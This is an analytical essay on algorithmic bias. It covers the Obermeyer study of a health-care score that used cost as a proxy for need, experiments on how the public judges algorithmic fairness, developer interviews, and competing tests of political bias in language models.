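In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a care programme, which gave people with complex needs extra appointments and more attention from nurses. Patients in the top 3 per cent of scores automatically qualified for consideration, and those above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctor for a decision. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

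The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. Its data included the algorithm's inputs, scores and prediction target, along with each patient's medical records. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year, and hospitals treated that prediction as a measure of need. Race was not an input.

At the score where patients automatically qualified, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Yet the scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. Both findings can be true because the health system spent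 $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to unequal access to care and to problems such as distrust and discrimination in treatment.

Several standard tests would have missed the problem. The algorithm was calibrated for its own target, as COMPAS was for arrests. By demographic parity, the score would even have appeared to favour Black patients, who made up about 12 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those who automatically qualified. That share was still too low for their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, and the Black share of those who automatically qualified rose to 46.5 per cent.

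That figure describes an ideal correction of the existing scores. To test the effect of changing the target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way and looked at the highest-scoring 3 per cent of patients under each.

| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
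|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so whether its accuracy fell or rose depends on the programme's purpose.

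Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer after finishing their analysis. The company repeated it on about 3.7 million of its own insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to include improvements in a later version, but the article does not report any change in what hospitals used. NIHCM's *Research Insights*, published by the foundation that funded the study, adds that the researchers offered other organisations free help with removing bias.

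### Why the health-care finding met less resistance

Later papers mostly treat the finding as settled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites it as an example of hidden bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses it as a known case for testing a new method of detecting biased labels.

One reason for the agreement is that the programme's stated purpose was to help people with complex health needs. Once people accept that the score should measure need, spending is plainly a poor measure, because a sick patient can have low spending. The developer could have defended cost as the right target, since the programme was partly meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues had a counterargument, that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce total costs. An insurer interested only in its own spending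 might still have preferred the original score, and by that standard the score was not biased.

The medical records were just as important because they linked each score to evidence about the same person's health that did not depend on spending alone. For COMPAS, researchers can use surveys to compare drug use with drug arrests across whole populations, but not to identify which of the 805 Black defendants in ProPublica's table actually committed no new crimes. In the health-care case, it was also unnecessary to assume that the groups were equally healthy. Black patients in the sample had more chronic conditions on average, and the complaint was that the score hid this difference.

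Counting chronic conditions is an imperfect check because a condition appears in the records only after someone diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care may be sicker than their records show. If so, the study's estimate of the disparity is too low. Hospitals also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme, but a count of conditions doesn't measure benefit.

The health-care study showed that a widely used score could be accurate and calibrated for its target and still pass over sicker Black patients, but it could not establish how often this happens. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. The developer's replication partly answers this concern because it found the same fault nationally, and other companies' tools also predicted cost. The COMPAS data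 come from one county, and there is no comparable replication with better records of offending.

Decisions also have to be studied separately from scores. At the hospital, 19.2 per cent of the patients who entered the programme were Black. If staff had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent. Obermeyer and colleagues say that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but by their own test the difference could easily be due to chance. In Virginia, according to a study that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than they gave white defendants with the same risk score, a gap that correcting the scores would not have removed.

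The contrast between the two cases fits the idea that people agree about bias more easily when they share a construct and can check the proxy, but it cannot prove that idea, because the cases differ in other ways. A wrong COMPAS score could help keep someone in jail, while a wrong health-care score could deny someone extra help. Northpointe was also answering a news story that called its product biased, whereas the health-care company, which the study did not name, had a chance to repeat the analysis and work on a remedy. A dispute over a health-care programme whose sponsors openly wanted to cut costs would be a better test, because the medical records would be just as good but the programme's purpose would be in doubt.

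## How the public and developers judge bias

If worldviews shape what people call bias, changing someone's belief about the source of a group difference should change whether they call an algorithm biased. Researchers can't rerun the COMPAS dispute with better crime records, but they can describe an imaginary algorithm to hundreds of people, change one detail, and see whether people judge its fairness differently. Few studies have tried to change people's beliefs. Most record who makes which judgments but don't measure the beliefs behind them.

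The evidence also comes from a narrow range of places. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) covered 39 studies of how fair people think algorithms are, and 23 of them took place in the United States.

### Early surveys and experiments

An early study, *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), concluded that demographic parity was the mathematical measure closest to ordinary judgement, although participants cared more about accuracy than equality when the stakes were high. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) cites studies with different results. In one, people preferred equal false positive rates for bail decisions. In another, they wanted both false positive and false negative rates to be equal for predictions of child maltreatment.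 For loans, people preferred decisions that took account of each applicant's repayment rate. The public doesn't seem to favour a single measure. A preference for demographic parity would fit the "we're all equal" (WAE) worldview, but people might also prefer it because equal rates are easy to understand.

Other early surveys looked for differences between respondents. *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness* (2017) asked whether a tool for predicting crime should reduce racial disparities even if that made it less accurate, with higher numbers meaning more support. Among people recruited through social media, women averaged 5.0 and men 3.9. Among students, women averaged 5.3 and men 4.4 before a class on the subject. After the class, the averages were 5.0 and 4.4, and the gap was no longer statistically significant.

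*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2020) found that people's political views were associated with what they considered fair in bail decisions. The current version of the paper uses a survey from December 2021, in which 329 people in the United States rated, from 1 to 7, whether an algorithm could fairly use each of eight facts about a defendant, such as the current charge, juvenile offences and race. Each step on a five-point scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative" went with a rating 0.236 points higher, or about one point between the two ends. None of the other nine traits studied, including age, education, gender and race, had a significant association with the average rating.

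Some facts were exceptions. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower than other people did, and the use of juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points lower. The sample was too small to detect medium-sized effects of the rarest experiences, such as working in law.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that conservatives tend to explain crime by individual choices and liberals by social conditions. That is close to a difference in worldview, but the survey had no question about the causes of crime. People of all political leanings also ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order, with the current charge near the top and race near the bottom. Conservatives gave almost all the facts higher ratings, so they may simply have trusted courts or algorithms more. The result is compatible with the idea that worldviews shape judgements of bias, but does not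 test that idea.

A randomised experiment gives better evidence of cause. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, analysed 579 responses from workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They told the workers that an algorithm would decide who earned a "Master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker saw a table of the algorithm's error rates and then received a randomly assigned pass or fail. In the biased version, the algorithm was wrong about 2.6 per cent of men and 10.7 per cent of women, with similar gaps by age and race. In the unbiased version, all the rates were close to 6.4 per cent.

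Failing lowered a worker's fairness rating by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, about two and a half times the 0.40-point drop from seeing the table showing group bias. Self-interest probably explains some of the effect of failing, but workers who expected to pass and then failed had also seen what looked like a mistake by the algorithm. Self-interest better explains why workers who expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they did.

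The biased table's effect also depended on who had built the algorithm. The table lowered ratings by about a point when an outside company had built the algorithm, but made almost no difference when the organisation's own staff had. (These figures hold the other details of the description at their starting values.) The workers were evidently considering more than the error rates. But Wang and colleagues gave the workers no reason for the gaps between groups, so the experiment can't show whether beliefs about causes matter.

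### Telling people about injustice

Lima and colleagues came closer to the question of worldviews. They ran one experiment on hiring with 598 US residents and another on bail with 595. Participants read about an algorithm trained on past human decisions. Some read that it treated similar candidates alike whatever their group, which the paper calls "fair". Others read that it favoured members of historically marginalised groups over similar candidates ("affirmative"), and others that it favoured members of historically privileged groups ("discriminatory"). A control group read nothing about how it treated groups. The descriptions did not use the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory", or say which groups were meant.

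Participants then rated the algorithm's fairness from 0 to 6. The table shows the differences between the average ratings.

| Comparison | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Fair algorithm minus affirmative | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Fair algorithm minus discriminatory | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Affirmative algorithm minus discriminatory | 0.9 | 0.2 (not significant) |

Most of the disagreement was about the affirmative algorithm. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated it about as highly as the fair one, while conservatives rated it about as low as the discriminatory one. In the bail experiment, political leaning did not significantly affect how people compared the algorithms, but race did. Participants who were not white rated the affirmative algorithm 0.79 points fairer than white participants did.

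The researchers also varied what participants did before rating the algorithms. A third read two paragraphs explaining that employers or courts had long treated marginalised groups worse and that some of this continues, and then rated how fair such decisions are in their country. Another third gave only the fairness rating, and the rest did neither. The paragraphs had no significant effect on ratings of any algorithm in either experiment. If people support correction because they believe an injustice has occurred, the paragraphs should have raised ratings of the affirmative algorithm.

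This is weak evidence against the idea that beliefs about injustice drive the verdict. In the hiring experiment, the paragraphs made people think hiring procedures slightly less fair but did not significantly change the other three ratings of hiring, so there was little change in belief that could affect how people judged the algorithm. In the bail experiment, the paragraphs lowered the general rating of bail decisions by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. Even if ratings of the affirmative algorithm had shifted by the same amount, the study would probably have missed it, because only about 50 people saw each combination of algorithm and background.

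Lima and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different beliefs about who is marginalised. When they asked participants to name marginalised groups, 82 per cent mentioned racial minorities, 23 per cent women or men, and 16 per cent people on low incomes. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to name most of these groups, which fits the explanation. But the analysis relates both the groups people named and their ratings to politics, and doesn't test whether naming a group predicts support for the affirmative algorithm among people with the same politics.

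The affirmative algorithm favours marginalised candidates over others "with similar qualifications", but its description leaves open whether those qualifications are similar only on paper. Someone who thinks that CVs understate one group's ability could see it as the algorithm that treats equally able people alike, like a college that adjusts SAT scores for hardship, while someone who trusts CVs would see favouritism. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether liberals and conservatives disagreed about CVs or about what society owes to people it has wronged.

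### Telling people that groups differ

In Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, the information concerned the groups themselves. Participants imagined a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of two races, A and B. In one question, a model trained only on Race A is right 88 per cent of the time, and a model trained only on Race B is right 78 per cent of the time. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems:

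- It is 88 per cent accurate for both races.
- It is 83 per cent accurate for both races.
- It is 88 per cent accurate for Race A and 78 per cent for Race B.

When the separate models were equally accurate, people preferred a final system that was also equally accurate. When the separate models differed by 10 points, the system that kept the difference got the highest average rating. People rated it clearly higher than the compromise in the middle. Its lead over the system with high accuracy for everyone was less certain and mostly not statistically significant.

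Tong and colleagues conclude that people accept unequal results when they regard the underlying difference as legitimate. But participants' preference for the third system over the first is odd, because the third is no better for Race A and 10 points worse for Race B. Participants may have doubted that a system could reach 88 per cent for Race B, or picked the numbers that matched the question. Tong and colleagues suggest that the original figures acted as an anchor. The figures describe how well a model works, not how common cancer is, because the researchers thought base rates would confuse people. The study therefore doesn't show how people react to learning that cancer is more common in one group than another.

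In some questions, which bear more directly on worldviews, the hospital had three or twenty times as much training data for Race A as for Race B. When the model for Race A was also more accurate, the shortage of data for Race B could explain the gap, and the ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. When the model for Race A was less accurate despite the extra data, a shortage could not explain the gap, and the system that kept the gap scored significantly higher in three of four comparisons. People seem to have been more willing to accept a gap when they could not attribute it to a shortage of data.

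This study comes closest, among these studies of algorithms, to testing whether the perceived cause of a gap changes people's verdict, but it isn't conclusive. The unequal system had the highest average rating in both situations, and a result that is significant in only one of them does not establish that the two differ. The sample is also unusual. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 did not finish, and the researchers removed another 109, for instance because they answered too quickly or inconsistently. The remaining 85 came mostly from technical backgrounds.

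### Separating factual beliefs from moral ones

A correlation between politics and ratings of fairness could arise in several ways. Liberals and conservatives may hold different beliefs about why groups differ. They may agree about the causes but disagree about which ones call for correction. Or their moral views may influence which facts they are willing to use.

Evidence for the last possibility long predates the debate about algorithms. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied "forbidden base rates", statistics such as crime rates by race that would improve a prediction but that a community finds offensive to use. The participants most committed to racial equality were the least willing to use such statistics and the angriest at people who did. Those who discovered that they had unwittingly used them tried to reaffirm their fair-mindedness.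 Refusing to use a group difference is therefore poor evidence that someone thinks the difference isn't real.

What people say may also differ from the beliefs they act on. Medical Xpress (2019) describes an experiment by Cao, Banaji and Kleiman-Weiner in which 199 people learned that a man and a woman had performed surgery. When asked which was more likely to be a doctor, 93 per cent said the two were equally likely. Across their experiments, the researchers found that participants criticised others for using statistics to judge one person more likely than another, but made the same kind of unequal judgement themselves.

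An experiment could separate the factual and moral parts of a worldview by fixing the factual part. Researchers could describe the college where 50 applicants in one group and 30 in the other pass the entrance test, and ask participants whether a college should select on present skill alone or also make up for bad schooling. They would then tell randomly chosen participants what caused the 20-point gap, check that they believe it, and ask how to divide the 80 places.

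| Stated cause of the whole gap | People who would select on present skill | People who would also make up for bad schooling |
|---|---|---|
| The test is faulty and the groups are equally able | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 |
| One group went to worse schools | 50 and 30 | 40 and 40 |
| Applicants in one group freely chose to study less | 50 and 30 | 50 and 30 |

If moral views work as assumed in the table, the two kinds of participant should disagree only in the middle row. A comparison group that is told nothing about the cause would show how much of the usual disagreement comes from beliefs about facts. Suppose liberals in this group are 30 percentage points more likely than conservatives to choose the 40–40 allocation, and the difference shrinks to 12 points among people who all believe worse schools were the cause. Different factual beliefs would then account for 18 of the 30 points. The other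 12 would come from moral views or something else correlated with politics.

None of the algorithm studies described here does this, but an experiment on pay comes close. Gagnon and Nosenzo (2026), in *Discrimination Preferences*, asked 3,537 adults, representative of the United Kingdom by age, ethnicity and sex, to make real decisions about bonuses for workers who had already done a task. For each decision, a participant usually chose six workers from a pool of 12, half from each of two groups, such as men and women. Participants saw how much of the task each group had completed, but not how much any one worker had. The researchers controlled these figures, so participants did not have to rely on their own beliefs about which group was more productive.

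When the two groups had done equally well, between 89 per cent (LGBTQ+ status) and 95 per cent (ethnicity) of participants opposed favouring either. When one group had done better on average and participants had nothing to gain from the choice, between 39 per cent (LGBTQ+ status) and 58 per cent (gender) rewarded the more productive group, while between 37 per cent (gender) and 50 per cent (LGBTQ+ status) still refused to favour either. When participants could earn more by choosing from the more productive group, about a third gave up money to avoid doing so.

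Changing the facts changed what many participants did, but participants who had the same facts still disagreed. Both parts of a worldview therefore seem to matter, at least for bonuses. However, Gagnon and Nosenzo fixed the size of the difference between groups but not its cause. Participants were more willing to reward a productivity gap between men and women than one involving LGBTQ+ workers. They may have had different moral attitudes to the two cases or guessed at different causes for the gaps.

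Gagnon and Nosenzo also describe an experiment by Cappelen and colleagues (2025) that did deal with causes. When participants did not know how hard a man and a woman had worked, they gave the lower performer more compensation if that person was the woman. They also believed that the lower-performing men had made less effort. The favouritism weakened when the researchers removed the uncertainty about effort. This is good evidence that beliefs about the cause of a difference affect whether people correct it. For algorithms, the evidence is mainly the small study by Tong and colleagues and the inconclusive null result from Lima and colleagues.

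### What developers define, measure and correct

Someone who dislikes a model can complain about it, but its developers usually decide whether anyone checks it for bias and what counts as a repair. Most recent evidence about how they decide comes from interviews.

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 software practitioners with experience across 23 countries. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy. As the interviews went on, they connected it with data quality, model behaviour, sensitive attributes such as race, and accountability. They worried mainly about unbalanced data, groups missing from the data, and faulty labels. Their remedies included plotting, balancing, cleaning and adding to the data. Documentation was patchy, testing was inconsistent, and practitioners often put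 performance, deadlines and unfinished features ahead of fairness.

Balancing the data can reduce representation bias, as in the heart-attack model, but it would not have corrected the managers' ratings in the hiring case. The practitioners mentioned faulty labels, so they were aware of measurement bias. But most of the remedies they listed change which records the model is trained on, and none involves asking whether a rating or a repayment record measures the right thing.

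Boufaied and colleagues make a similar assumption in their introduction. They call race and gender sensitive but treat credit scores and income as legitimate grounds for a loan because these are "objective and task-relevant". This is close to the "what you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG) worldview, and a lender who held it would have no reason to ask whether lenient clerks had distorted the credit records. Confusion over the definitions is also not limited to developers. The paper gives demographic parity and statistical parity as two names for the same measure in one place, and says in another that the two conflict.

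Malone-Gawu (2025) heard quite different views in interviews with nine people who design, build or govern AI systems, reported in the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*. The interviewees traced bias to historical inequities, to design assumptions that left people out, and to pressure to work fast. They said that technical fixes alone could not make a system fair, and that individual teams or companies settle on their own definitions of fairness. The contrast with the other 26 participants may reflect the researchers' questions as much as the participants' beliefs. Malone-Gawu planned the study around intersectionality, a theory of how race, gender, class and other categories combine to disadvantage people, whereas Boufaied and colleagues approached fairness as a software requirement.

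McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom who worked in jobs such as data analysis, cyber security and customer support. None was a machine-learning engineer. Twelve raised the risk of bias built into AI systems, but six reported a lack of systematic testing for it, and six reported a lack of time or money to test for and correct it. Ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on trust. These numbers count only the people who raised each point, so the nine who did not mention a lack of systematic testing may also have worked for companies that do not test systematically.

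All three studies are small, and people who talk to a researcher about fairness have some reason to sound concerned about it. Their complaints about deadlines are believable, especially since more than one study reports them. But interviews can't show which biases developers would have corrected with more time, or whether their beliefs about why groups differ would have affected that choice.

### Toolkits and available data

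Developers can use fairness toolkits, software packages that calculate measures such as demographic parity and often include ways to reduce gaps between groups. A toolkit needs data on each person's group to compare groups, and it also needs recorded outcomes to compare error rates. Both requirements could affect which biases a developer notices.

Many developers lack the group labels needed to check for bias. Boufaied and colleagues summarise a 2019 study by Holstein and colleagues, based on interviews and a survey of 267 practitioners. It found that practitioners were more concerned with collecting data than with the algorithms and measures researchers had concentrated on, and that they often had to audit their systems with little demographic information. A bank that records its customers' gender but not their ethnicity can use a toolkit to find a gender gap but not an ethnic one. The labels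 available seem to affect research in a similar way, as most of the papers that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed studied gender.

A less obvious problem is that a toolkit normally treats the recorded outcome as correct. A developer could therefore get a report showing no bias for the simulated bank with lenient clerks, or for the hospital score that predicted cost.

There is less evidence about how toolkits affect what developers pay attention to in practice. Eight of the 15 people whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed complained of a lack of tools for assessing AI, which suggests that many companies are not yet using any. McCormack and colleagues also cite earlier findings that existing toolkits take an impractical amount of human effort, and that developers struggle to turn real situations into the quantities a toolkit requires. These findings identify obstacles to using toolkits, but they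 don't show that the choice of toolkit changes which biases developers correct.

A simple experiment could test whether tools steer developers' attention. Researchers could give several teams the same hiring records, in which managers rated women lower than men. Some teams, chosen at random, would get a toolkit that reports gaps between groups, and the others would get a questionnaire that asks what each column measures and who recorded it. If tools steer attention, the teams with the toolkit should mostly adjust the model's scores, and more of the teams with the questionnaire should check the ratings.

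## Testing language models for bias where no correct answer is agreed

A researcher can check a lending model against repayment records, even if the records are unfair. No comparable record shows what a chatbot's essay on immigration should have said. Even an essay with no false claims can favour one side through what it includes. Anyone who calls such an essay biased has to choose something to compare it with, and different choices can lead to opposite verdicts.

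### Pictures of doctors

Image generators are a simple example of the problem. As with the image search for "CEO", someone has to choose between showing the actual share of women and an equal one. If women make up 40 per cent of a country's doctors, 100 pictures of a doctor could show 40 women or 50. The period named in the prompt can also matter. A user who asks for a doctor in a London hospital in 1850 probably expects a man, because the profession was then almost closed to women.

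In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War and of American founding fathers who were not white. After users posted the pictures online, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people and had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Hardly anyone defended the pictures of soldiers, because there is a historical record of who served in the German army in 1943. There is no such record to check a picture of "a doctor" against, so the same tuning would have been defensible for that prompt.

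### Distance from party voters

Requests about politics seldom come with such a record either. Researchers and companies have built tests for political bias anyway, partly because the White House has demanded "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors since July 2025. The tests differ mainly in their baselines.

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from these messages. Combining every template with every issue in neutral, positive and negative wordings gives 2,490,576 prompts. They used 1,000 of the templates to test eight models current in November 2024: GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2. Each model answered each prompt five times, and the researchers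 used Llama to sort the answers on a five-point scale from wholly in favour to wholly against.

Röttger and colleagues define issue bias as a consistent tendency to take one stance on an issue, even if that stance is neutral, so finding it requires no baseline. When prompts were worded neutrally, GPT-4o-mini had a majority stance on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of them that stance was positive or negative. They do not regard all of these biases as faults, since nearly everyone wants a model to write against domestic violence.

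A baseline comes in when they turn to partisan bias. For 20 of the issues, they took the views of self-described Democratic and Republican voters from iSideWith.com, a website where volunteers answer policy questions. They gave voters and models the same kind of score,

score = share in favour − share against,

which runs from −1 to 1. The models were closer to Democratic voters on 17 of the 20 issues. Their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On ten issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party. Democrats split almost evenly on the death penalty (−0.04), for example, but the models clearly opposed it (−0.51 to −0.47).

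The lean is large, but distance from voters is a poor measure of neutrality. On legalising same-sex marriage, Republican voters scored −0.24, and Democratic voters scored +0.88 or +0.96 (the paper gives both figures). A model that gave the two sides equal space in every text would score 0, much closer to the Republican score. To be equally far from both parties, it would have to favour legalisation 32 or 36 percentage points more often than it opposed it. The same score can also describe either a divided electorate or a writer who presents both sides.

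Röttger and colleagues caution that the 20 issues may not represent American politics, and that models may support same-sex marriage because companies trained them to encourage fairness and kindness, rather than to agree with Democrats.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) avoid the phrase "political bias" in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They argue that if bias means a deviation from neutrality, political bias is not well defined, because political neutrality isn't. They had 43 models vote on bills, decide court cases and answer survey questions, then placed them on the same scales as American legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters. Models that looked moderate overall often combined strongly liberal positions on some topics with strongly conservative ones on others, so a model's average distance from a party can hide strong positions on individual topics.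 In a separate experiment, people who discussed a policy with a model did not detectably change their views unless the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. A model's default lean may therefore matter less for persuasion than many of these studies assume.

### Approval from both sides

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines its baseline, a neutral answer, by the approval of people on opposing sides of an issue. Let s₁ and s₂ be an answer's average approval from each side, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The neutral answer is the one on this frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|. The frontier condition is needed because an answer that both sides disliked equally would also be balanced.

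They tested the idea on 20 American issues. For each issue, they took ten questions from Reddit, some neutral and some heated, and collected eight answers to each question. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. The other three, all written by GPT 5.4, were one from each side's perspective and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side. The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

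| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

These scores are average ratings, not percentages of people. A score of 0.75 means that the average participant agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and the balanced answers scored slightly below that.

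On average, Grok's default answers were as evenly balanced as GPT's balanced ones, but both sides approved of them less, and they reached the frontier on only one issue in 20. Grok's answers also leaned in opposite directions on different issues, with liberals preferring those on abortion and conservatives preferring those on deportation.

On average, participants' approval of balanced answers was less than 10 points below their approval of answers that took their own side. The gap was much larger on some issues, such as abortion for conservatives (26 points) and moving police funding to social services for liberals (14 points). The balanced answers had the same form on every issue, and Stray and colleagues attribute these larger gaps to people who objected to any mention of the other side. Even on school vouchers, where the best answers scored 0.70 with both sides, one participant wrote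 that there "are not two sides of this coin". Heated questions also lowered approval, especially for the default answers.

The formula gives both sides equal weight, an assumption that Stray and colleagues call a "symmetry prior". They answer the objection that treating a powerful and a powerless side alike preserves the existing order by arguing that equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one, that favouring either side would drive the other to separate sources of information, and that people dispute which side has the power. These are good reasons to want some chatbots that both sides trust, but weaker reasons to call any other chatbot biased, since one side can disapprove of an answer because it is right.

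Stray and colleagues limited the study to questions about values for much the same reason. They expect people on each side to give misleading arguments lower ratings, which would push answers towards the truth, but they have not tested this. Neither side would notice a falsehood that both believed.

A simpler approach is to ask users which way an answer leans. In a study described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt produced answers that more users trusted. A model could also avoid slant by refusing to answer, but few users would find that helpful.

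### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test based on the company's published rules for how its models should behave. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms
- amplifying the political stance in the user's question
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- emphasising one side where several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for a one-sided answer
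- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

The company wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. A grading model, GPT-5 thinking, scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Among the older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions affected the models most. Even the reference answers the company wrote as examples of objectivity did not score 0.

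OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's actual answers show signs of political bias. That is a share of all answers, including those about recipes and computer code. If one answer in 1,000 dealt with politics, 0.01 per cent of all answers would be a tenth of the political ones.

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic compares a model's answers with each other. Testers send the model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, for instance about Democratic and Republican health policies. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. On 1,350 such pairs covering 150 topics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66.

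The testers gave Claude, Grok and Llama their system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts) but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any, so the comparison was not quite equal. Anthropic says such prompts can appreciably change the results. The results also depend on which model does the grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of the pairs they both graded, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral without doing what the user had asked. The two graders differed most over Llama 4.

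In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported a main even-handedness score within about a percentage point of those for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, so this score now does little to distinguish Anthropic's models. Sonnet 5 did mention opposing views nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was still reporting on even-handedness in September 2026, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

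Anthropic counts mentions of opposing views in a model's favour, but Röttger and colleagues count them as a mild distortion when the user has asked for one side. When they told GPT-4o-mini to write positively about each of 212 issues, it usually added some drawbacks on 77 of them. A user who wants a speech for a debating contest would probably prefer Röttger and colleagues' standard, while a teacher worried about propaganda might prefer Anthropic's.

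### One question, three answers

Suppose a user asks whether same-sex marriage should be legal. One model always gives a paragraph for each side, another always says yes and gives reasons, and another always declines to answer. The table shows how each model would probably do.

| Test | A paragraph for each side | Yes, with reasons | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from party voters | Closer to Republicans | Closer to Democrats | Closer to Republicans |
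| Balanced approval | Passes if both sides approve about equally | Fails | Fails, because another answer would please both sides more |
| OpenAI's five faults | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The two-paragraph answer passes OpenAI's test but leans Republican when measured by its distance from voters. Anthropic's main measure requires a pair of requests, so it cannot be applied to any of these answers alone. The model that says yes might still write equally good essays for and against on request, and would then count as even-handed on that pair.

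The table depends on a decision about whether the question is open. Few people would want a paragraph for each side on whether racial discrimination is wrong, and someone who sees same-sex marriage as the same kind of question will regard an answer that gives each side a paragraph as the biased one. OpenAI's rule depends on which views are "legitimate". Stray and colleagues suggest including a position when enough people hold it, which is easier to apply, but which positions qualify then depends on the country and the decade.

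### Bias or positionality

In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue that "bias" is the wrong word for most of what language models do. If bias is a departure from a norm, as general theories hold, anyone who calls something biased has to name the norm, which people often fail to do. For systems that make decisions, a law, a protected attribute or a benchmark can supply the norm. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that nothing supplies it in the general use of language models, where there is no decision to audit and no counterfactual output (what the system would have produced if some detail had been different). In art and literature, a distinctive voice may also be exactly what people value.

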